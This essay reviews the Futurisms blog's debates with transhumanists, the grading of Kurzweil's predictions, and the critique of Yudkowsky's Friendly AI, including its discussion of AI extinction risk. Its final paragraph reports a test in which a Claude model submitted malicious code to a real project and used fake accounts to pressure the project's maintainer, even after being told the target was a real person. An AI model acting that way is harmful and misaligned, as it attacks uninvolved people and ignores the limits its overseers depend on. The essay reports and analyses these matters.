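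Schulman also went to the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard in June 2010, where Ronald Bailey of *Reason* compared laws against enhanced people to laws against racial minorities. Bailey admitted that the movement had trouble finding political allies because no enhanced people existed yet. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis (2010) that this admission pointed to much bigger problems than Bailey let on, and that transhumanists, who were mostly white men, were unlikely heirs to the civil rights movement. A reader objected, correctly, that the make-up of the audience had no bearing on whether the comparison was sound.

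The party afterwards went better. People talked freely to Schulman once he had made clear that he was not secretly hoping to ban things, and he and the writer Ramez Naam agreed that Albert Einstein's life was better than that of someone who only eats ice cream. Schulman was struck by how much the guests enjoyed the beer, the barbecue and meeting each other in person. He argued in The New Atlantis that none of this could happen among beings who had no need to eat, travel or struggle to get to know someone, and he found it hard to believe that the guests understood what they wanted instead. A reader answered that posthumans could keep eating and conversation if they liked them. That is a fair reply to the claim that such pleasures would disappear, but it doesn't quite address Schulman's point, because a meal that one can switch off, among friends one can fully understand, might be a different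 experience.

### How accurate was Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made a long list of predictions about life in 2009. The bloggers meant to grade them but never did. In March 2012 Alex Knapp graded them in *Forbes* and found most of them wrong. One of the bloggers welcomed the result in The New Atlantis. His favourite was the prediction that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp had pointed out that the technology bubble burst soon after the book appeared, and that computers arguably made possible the financial products behind the later crash. The blogger granted that Kurzweil had made a few good points in reply, but noted that he had also cited a detailed report on his own accuracy without mentioning that he had written it.

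Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which together make 86%, and rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" predictions had not come true by the end of 2009 but were only a few years away. Kurzweil considered this fair because he had made his forecasts by decade. He accused his critics of picking out the few failures and ignoring the rest. In another count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had divided the same book into 108 predictions and passed 102 of them, or 94%.

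The most careful outside check came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, who split the book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online to grade them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, allowed Kurzweil two extra years but no benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to gain an advantage. In 531 assessments, the volunteers marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest, Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*. For a second group of volunteers, who could choose which statements to grade, the figures were 30% and 57%. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded far more strictly and counted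 7% as true.

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins, but a reader in 1999 would surely have expected the computer to be in the shirt itself. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, so that he could say most portable computers had no keyboard. That second reading is strained, but the prediction was a good one by Armstrong's own test, since anyone who had bet in 1999 on pocket computers without keyboards would have done very well.

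The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. The book forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained that this counted as two predictions, one false and one true, although the true one required almost no foresight.

Armstrong's 42% is the most trustworthy of these figures, because he set written rules and Kurzweil did not grade himself. It is much better than guessing, since most specific statements about the world ten years ahead turn out false, but it is hard to say how good it is because Armstrong did not test other forecasters the same way. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, with assessors in Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*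 (2020), finding more than half of them strongly wrong. One reader noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, and had done much better on software, where he foresaw wide use of neural networks and everyday machine translation.

This pattern matters for Kurzweil's most famous forecast, that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, because that forecast is mostly about software. It sounded extravagant in 2009, but as of December 2026 it looks quite likely to come true in some form. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kurzweil's own standard was a demanding version of the Turing test, and there are three years left for a computer to pass it. If "human-level" means matching people at everything, including open-ended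 research and manual work, the date is still doubtful. Kurzweil was right less than half the time about gadgets, but he may be nearly right about the thing that matters most, and here Keiper's general disbelief looks worse than his two colleagues' caution.

### Arguing with the transhumanists

Michael Anissimov, who wrote the transhumanist blog Accelerating Future, attacked Futurisms in November 2009. He quoted an article that called all the prominent opponents of transhumanism religious, and named Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. He suggested that such people wanted immortality as much as he did but expected to get it "through magic".

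Keiper or Schulman replied in The New Atlantis on 29 November that calling an argument religious does not refute it. He added that Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben gave reasons anyone could assess without sharing a faith, and that nobody at Futurisms had defended suffering as a path to paradise. Anissimov partly backed down in the comments, agreeing that he had not refuted anything and saying he had meant religious bioethicists in general. He still assumed the bloggers were believers and thought that a person's religion shapes what he finds important.

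The bloggers won this exchange. Schulman's question about copying brains would be just as good even if all three were devout. In a later New Atlantis reply to the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan, one of them even used the argument that death is nothing to us, which comes from Epicurus, who is often considered an early atheist.

But they did not always follow their own rule. If it is lazy to dismiss Kass as a believer, that applies to Kurzweil too, yet the same reply to Anissimov described transhumanist arguments as based largely on "faith and fantasy". Nearly two months earlier, when a reader compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven, the answer under Schulman's post was "you're quite right".

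Anissimov also asked whether the bloggers wanted to ban all enhancement or only to regulate it carefully, which he would have supported. The blogger who answered his comment ignored this question, though it was probably the most useful one anyone asked them.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked for a single paper by an opponent of enhancement that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing, by which he meant work on the level of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the economist Robin Hanson, or himself, but not Kurzweil. The blogger answered that Yudkowsky had no right to decide which transhumanists were serious, and that Kurzweil sold more books than any of the others and had the place of honour at the Summit. The blogger also pointed to Rubin, who had discussed More and Bostrom in a 2008 book chapter and had replied to Bostrom in a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics.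 Bostrom had declined the chance to respond. A commenter then conceded that the 2008 chapter "seems reasonably engaged".

So the bloggers met the challenge as Yudkowsky had put it, and they were entitled to criticise the movement's most popular author. Still, Yudkowsky had a point that they spent their time on easy opponents, which was also Schulman's criticism of Kurzweil. In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), Yudkowsky had already gone through the same list of Kurzweil's predictions and written that "it's not looking good". Kurzweil's mistakes about jewellery and roads are therefore no evidence against Yudkowsky, whose worry about the goals of a superhuman machine does not depend on when it arrives.

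Anissimov later wrote about what he saw as a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking, and credited Futurisms, particularly an essay by Rubin, with prompting him. This is the best evidence that the blog changed anyone's mind. The response in The New Atlantis was rather ungracious. It welcomed the concession but did not explain the problem, and made fun of Anissimov for finding it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets damage the human body, since bullets are meant to do that. But people wear bulletproof vests because they also find that damage unacceptable.

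Kyle Munkittrick, who worked for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, was a friendlier opponent. He wrote that nearly every post on Futurisms made him bang his head on his desk, but out of respect. The quarrel began with a series of essays on problems within transhumanism by James Hughes, a sociologist at the same institute. One was that faith in reason can lead to rule by experts, or by a benevolent machine. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) quoted a similar warning, that the movement's Enlightenment beliefs could "validate technocratic authoritarianism". Hughes rejected despotism but ended by saying he too would be tempted if he could convince himself that an enlightened despot was the only way forward. Rubin took this to mean that transhumanists would really like a despot.

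Munkittrick (2010), in *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*, accused Rubin of picking out one line and ignoring the argument before it. Keiper answered that all three bloggers had read the whole series, and that the line came from the last paragraph, where readers would expect an author's considered view. Munkittrick's argument was stronger, because Hughes wrote "if" and had just spent an essay explaining why he was not convinced. Keiper could have said that Hughes seemed to reject despotism only because it was unnecessary, not because it was wrong, but he argued only from where the line appeared.

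Munkittrick's larger complaint was that he did not know "what the writers for Futurisms stand for, merely what they stand against". He asked them whether they opposed improving people's mental abilities, and why. Keiper replied in a cordial email that the blog's writers had started it to monitor and criticise a movement, and had no plan to set out a grand philosophy of their own. He wrote that they were less like chefs than "the food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant".

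That is a good defence of criticism in general, since a critic can recognise a fault without knowing how to do better. But the critic still has to explain the fault. Munkittrick had asked for reasons about one specific enhancement, which the bloggers could have given without a complete philosophy. Baumann's essay on inwardness, which *The New Atlantis* published late in 2010, supplied some of the reasons Munkittrick wanted.

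One of the bloggers posted a photograph of the actress Audrey Hepburn to start a discussion about what makes a human being good. Munkittrick asked whether it was her beauty, her kindness or her fashion sense, and whether sparing her the miscarriages she suffered would have made her any less. The blogger replied in The New Atlantis that he would enjoy that debate, but that transhumanists had little interest in human excellence because they expected to leave it behind and thought every idea of it was a product of its time. He did not say what he thought was good about her, or address Munkittrick's point about the miscarriages, where relieving her suffering would plainly have taken away nothing that anyone admired in her.

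## Why did Keiper and Schulman reject "Friendly" AI?

Keiper and Schulman thought nobody could guarantee that a thinking machine would act well. They also doubted that a machine with no needs of its own could understand what people want. They made this case in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, summer 2011), which challenged Yudkowsky, who had complained on Futurisms that critics ignored serious transhumanists like him.

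Keiper and Schulman's best-remembered argument, cited in Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, is that nobody will ever be able to guarantee friendly behaviour in AI. They were probably right. But Yudkowsky had not promised the kind of guarantee they attacked, and making a machine safer can be worthwhile even if nobody can make it perfectly safe.

### Rubin's robots

Keiper and Schulman were responding to an essay by Rubin in the same issue, *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011). Rubin built it around *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, who eventually kill every human being but one. Rubin found five ideas of a good robot among the characters: one that obeys without complaint, one that frees everybody from work, one that makes money, one that is our equal, and one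 that can love. Most of these characters mean well, but their good intentions help cause the disaster. A visitor who pities the robots persuades a scientist to make some of them more human, and one of those starts the revolt. Even before the revolt, women have stopped having children, which another character blames on a life without work or need. Rubin feared that real engineers would make machines more responsible in order to relieve people of responsibility.

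Rubin also posed a dilemma about moral machines. If a machine judges right and wrong no better than we do, it is dangerous to give it more power than we have. If it judges better, some of its decisions will look wrong to us, and we will not know whether it is mistaken or has understood something we don't.

This is a strong argument, and Keiper and Schulman could have developed it further. We already live with a mild form of the problem, since few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning. But they can find out how many of the surgeon's patients survive. Such a record helps much less when a machine makes a one-time decision, or one whose results take fifty years to appear.

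In 2011 Rubin called a sentient machine "perhaps an impossible dream". After deep learning had in effect let machines begin to teach themselves, Rubin (2018) thought trying to build a humanlike mind might not be "a fool's errand" in the long run.

### Why take it seriously?

In 2007, Keiper had told nanoethicists to wait until there was something to be ethical about, so he needed to justify writing about machines that did not exist. He and Schulman admitted that thinking about machine morality "could be a big waste of time", but they gave two reasons for doing it anyway.

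Keiper and Schulman pointed to the transhumanist movement, which they called fringe but growing. It had think tanks, bestselling authors, a project at Oxford and a "university" backed by Google and NASA. They also noted that military robots were already gaining some autonomy. American doctrine required a human to approve every use of force, but Keiper and Schulman expected that as weapons became faster, commanders would come to see this approval as an intolerable delay.

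A movement's influence is a reason to answer its members, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines will come. The second reason is much stronger, because armed drones were already flying. Yet the essay hardly mentions drones after the introduction and spends most of its length on Yudkowsky's far more speculative machines.

### The argument about guarantees

Yudkowsky held that a machine could be moral without having a human kind of mind. Keiper and Schulman replied that if its mind were too strange for us to understand, we could hardly vouch for its conduct. Engineers might instead ignore what goes on inside the machine and give it rules. But somebody would have to choose the rules, and philosophers have disagreed about the right ones for more than two thousand years. To guarantee ethical behaviour, programmers would first have to "solve all of ethics".

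A more modest plan is to give robots only a few basic moral rules. The most famous are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in 1940. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Many of Asimov's plots come from the ways his laws of robotics go wrong, so the laws are an odd blueprint for real robots, though some roboticists have quoted them with approval. Keiper and Schulman took a list of common objections from the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall. Armies and companies would have reasons to leave the laws out. The laws may be too simple for the world, or they may work too well, leading robots to protect humanity as a whole and not just individual people. Some critics also think the laws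 are unfair to the robots.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine that would want to act well, and so have no reason to look for loopholes, instead of imposing laws on a reluctant one. He described this as "creating a Friendly will, not controlling an unFriendly will". Such a machine may be safer than one that resents its rules, but Keiper and Schulman answered that he still had to say what acting well meant. In the definition they quoted, a friendly AI does what people ask, does not cause involuntary pain, death or bodily alteration, does not violate anyone's "personal environment", and tries to address such harms when it sees them. They noted that this is almost the same as Asimov's first two laws.

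Their main example is a robot babysitter that a busy couple leave with their young children. One child asks for a bowl of ice cream. By Yudkowsky's definition the robot should say yes, because the child has asked and ice cream causes no involuntary pain or death. But a robot that knows some physiology will consider the fat and sugar and perhaps say no, though it may also know that children can eat too little fat. Keiper and Schulman ask whether it matters if the child has had dinner or only wants a little, and how much force the robot may use if the child starts eating without permission. They also ask what the robot should do if the child is terribly sad and nothing else will help, or if new studies suggest that chemicals used in making dairy products interfere with some children's development.

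Keiper and Schulman concluded that the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law before it could be sure it was doing the right thing. The case of a child climbing a tree is harder still, because children may need to take real physical risks to grow up well.

The example shows that Yudkowsky's definition does not settle even small questions, but not that the robot would be a bad babysitter. A teenage babysitter can't settle the science of dairy products either, and parents are satisfied if the teenager is sensible, keeps the children away from the bleach and calls them when in doubt. No babysitter could pass Keiper and Schulman's test, so we learn little about robots when one fails it.

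They also imagined an armed robot watching a man about to shoot someone, with no time to do anything except shoot him first. The robot violates Yudkowsky's definition whether or not it fires. The right choice may also change if the gunman is a police officer, or if the intended victim is a mad scientist who alone knows a cure for cancer. This is a better example than the ice cream because the robot has no time to call anyone. It also supports their most important point, that better prediction does not remove a dilemma. A machine might predict every consequence of each choice and still need a way to weigh them, and people disagree about how much each one matters.

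### Can something without needs be a friend?

Keiper and Schulman's second argument would apply even if everyone agreed about ethics. They took it from Hans Jonas, the philosopher who had influenced Kass. Jonas held that only living things have needs, because an organism must constantly renew itself or die. He thought hunger, fear and love grow out of that condition and turn things in the world into goals. Keiper and Schulman inferred that a machine with no longings, however rational, could not comprehend ours. They concluded that a being without longings very like our own "cannot be our friend".

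This argument conflates understanding a longing, sympathising with it and acting well towards the person who has it. A doctor who has never wanted a drink can understand an alcoholic's craving well enough to treat it, and can treat it properly without feeling much sympathy. Yudkowsky asked only for the last of these. He used "Friendly" for outward behaviour that people would call friendly, and wrote that the word did not mean copying human instincts for friendship. The conclusion that such a machine cannot be our friend may therefore be true without being an objection to his proposal.

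The argument about sympathy is harder to dismiss. A being that understands what people want but does not care may be more dangerous than one that does not understand. But Yudkowsky feared this too, and he wanted to design caring into AI because he did not expect it to appear by itself. To rule out such a design, Keiper and Schulman needed to show that only a living body can produce something that works like caring. Jonas asserted this, and Keiper's 2006 claim that a person is not a machine does not prove it.

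They also objected that a successful Friendly AI would undermine freedom. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested that people might need an "AI Nanny" more than a Friendly AI, because the machines would know better than us what was good for us. Keiper and Schulman wrote that individual liberty would then become "meaningless", and wondered why so many libertarians liked the idea. They argued that libertarianism depends on man being the only rational creature.

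That last step is weak, because people don't lose the right to run their own lives when someone much smarter comes along. But the worry behind it is a good one, as one of Yudkowsky's own scenarios shows. In 2001 he imagined an AI acting as an operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it physically impossible to hurt people without their permission and otherwise leave them alone. People in that world could do almost anything they liked, but only as long as the AI allowed it, much like a slave with an indulgent master.

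### What had Yudkowsky actually proposed?

Keiper and Schulman took their definition of friendliness from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length paper that was already ten years old. Yudkowsky began the definition with the word "Intuitively", which Rubin kept when he quoted it but Keiper and Schulman dropped. They also joined the definition to a passage from another part of the paper, about the machine trying to do something when it sees harm. Yudkowsky called descriptions of this kind "interim results, not the ultimate bedrock of Friendliness". He used the definition as more than an illustration, adopting it as his "assumed model" of what a friendly machine should do, but he expected to replace it.

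Yudkowsky considered it a small part of the job. He divided the work into getting a machine to make the right decision, getting it to learn what the right decision is, and getting it to want to learn. He thought only the third problem was peculiar to Friendly AI. A machine that wanted to learn might ask its programmers about real and imaginary cases, ask for their reasons, and work out general principles from the answers. He was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, and wanted a machine that would find and correct them. He wrote that the field "does not consist of drawing up endless lists of proscriptions".

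Keiper and Schulman did not address Yudkowsky's proposal to have the machine learn friendly behaviour, though Rubin had described it in the essay they were answering. Rubin had also objected that somebody must judge whether the machine has learned well. To do that, they need to know which behaviour is friendly, which is the question Yudkowsky had put off.

People can often recognise what they cannot define, which answers part of this objection. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95% of people would object to an AI that exterminated humanity to solve a mathematical problem, and they would not need a theory of ethics to do so. But recognition doesn't help when people disagree about a case, as they would about the man with the gun.

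Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to deal with disagreement. He imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred will go by what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent machine do this for everybody. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. If people would not want such a machine, it should shut itself down or replace itself with something they did want.

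He also had an answer to the ice cream problem seven years before Keiper and Schulman raised it. When people's wishes are too uncertain or contradictory to work out, a young Friendly AI "does not guess" but calls a programmer or stops. By that rule, a robot babysitter could ring the parents.

Nobody knows how to carry out this plan, and Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap it within a year. It also assumes that people would agree about a good deal if they were wiser, and Keiper and Schulman should have attacked that assumption. They believed that moral reasoning "will always be essential but unfinished". If they were right, wiser people might go on disagreeing, and the machine would have little agreement to act on. Its programmers would still have to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and Yudkowsky admitted that their choice of starting point would matter a great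 deal. So part of the objection still holds, but the essay's charge that Friendly AI theorists have "just closed their eyes" to the hard questions of ethics is untrue of Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky even agreed with his critics that no list of rules would be enough. In 2004 he argued that human beings have hundreds of drives, and that a machine built on ten commandments would ignore everything the commandments left out. It might, for example, keep people from harm but take away their liberty, as Keiper and Schulman feared the AI Nanny would. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues repeated that human values are "extremely complicated", and suggested that a machine might have to learn them by watching people and asking questions.

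Keiper and Schulman's worst mistake was to tell readers that Yudkowsky's advanced machines would be "utterly unconcerned with either wiping out or reforming" human beings. The sentence they had just quoted from him begins "Even if an AI tries to exterminate humanity", and in it he mocked only the idea that the machine would make speeches about humans being obsolete. In 2004 he wrote that if careless people managed to build a superintelligence, it would most likely kill everyone. He and his co-authors explained in 2010 that such a machine would need no malice, because it might have other uses for the energy and materials that keep people alive. Rubin read him more carefully and saw that an AI might destroy mankind without giving a speech.

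Yudkowsky thought that somebody would build very powerful machines whatever he did, and that they would probably kill everyone unless their makers took great care. He could therefore think work on Friendly AI was worthwhile even without a guarantee that it would succeed. Keiper and Schulman's essay instead makes Friendly AI look like a plan to build perfect servants, which sensible people could decline.

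### Guarantees and better odds

If careful design cut the chance of a catastrophe from, say, 20% to 10%, it would be one of the most useful things anyone had ever done, even though it would guarantee nothing. Keiper and Schulman showed that moral disagreement is an obstacle to a guarantee, but they gave no reason to think it would stop designers from reducing the risk.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "Nothing in this world is perfectly safe" and that the question was how to reduce the risk. In the 2010 paper, he and his colleagues said they could not guarantee what would happen once a machine acted in the world, but they hoped to guarantee what it was trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from its program that it would win, but an inspector could see that it was looking for winning moves.

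Yudkowsky demanded near-perfection before Keiper and Schulman did. He expected a machine that could improve itself to become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, and he thought its makers should plan on having no chance to repair a fatal mistake. A method that usually works offers little reassurance if he was right, but much more if AI improves slowly enough for people to find and fix its faults. The strength of the guarantee argument therefore depends on how fast machines improve, which the essay does not discuss.

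Schulman also objected on engineering grounds. In his blog quarrel with Anissimov, he wrote in The New Atlantis that anyone who knew the basics of computer security would "laugh at the notion" of guaranteeing how highly complex software will behave, let alone that it will be friendly. He later described the 2011 essay in The New Atlantis as showing that a sentient, autonomous being with guaranteed friendliness was "a technical impossibility", although most of the essay's argument is about ethics.

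This goes too far as a general claim about software. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, and have a computer check every step of the proof. In 2009, researchers proved in this way that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as a written specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years.

But nobody can prove a property without first stating it exactly, and nobody can state friendliness exactly. The seL4 proof also covers ordinary code, which people can read line by line, while a large neural network has no readable list of aims like the one Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to inspect. Schulman is still right on the narrow question of guaranteeing friendliness.

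AI companies now write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains values and relies on Claude's good judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules for whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Neither company waited for philosophers to agree, and their models handle most everyday requests sensibly, including ones like the ice cream example. This is fairly good evidence that engineers can improve a machine's conduct without solving ethics first.

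*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.
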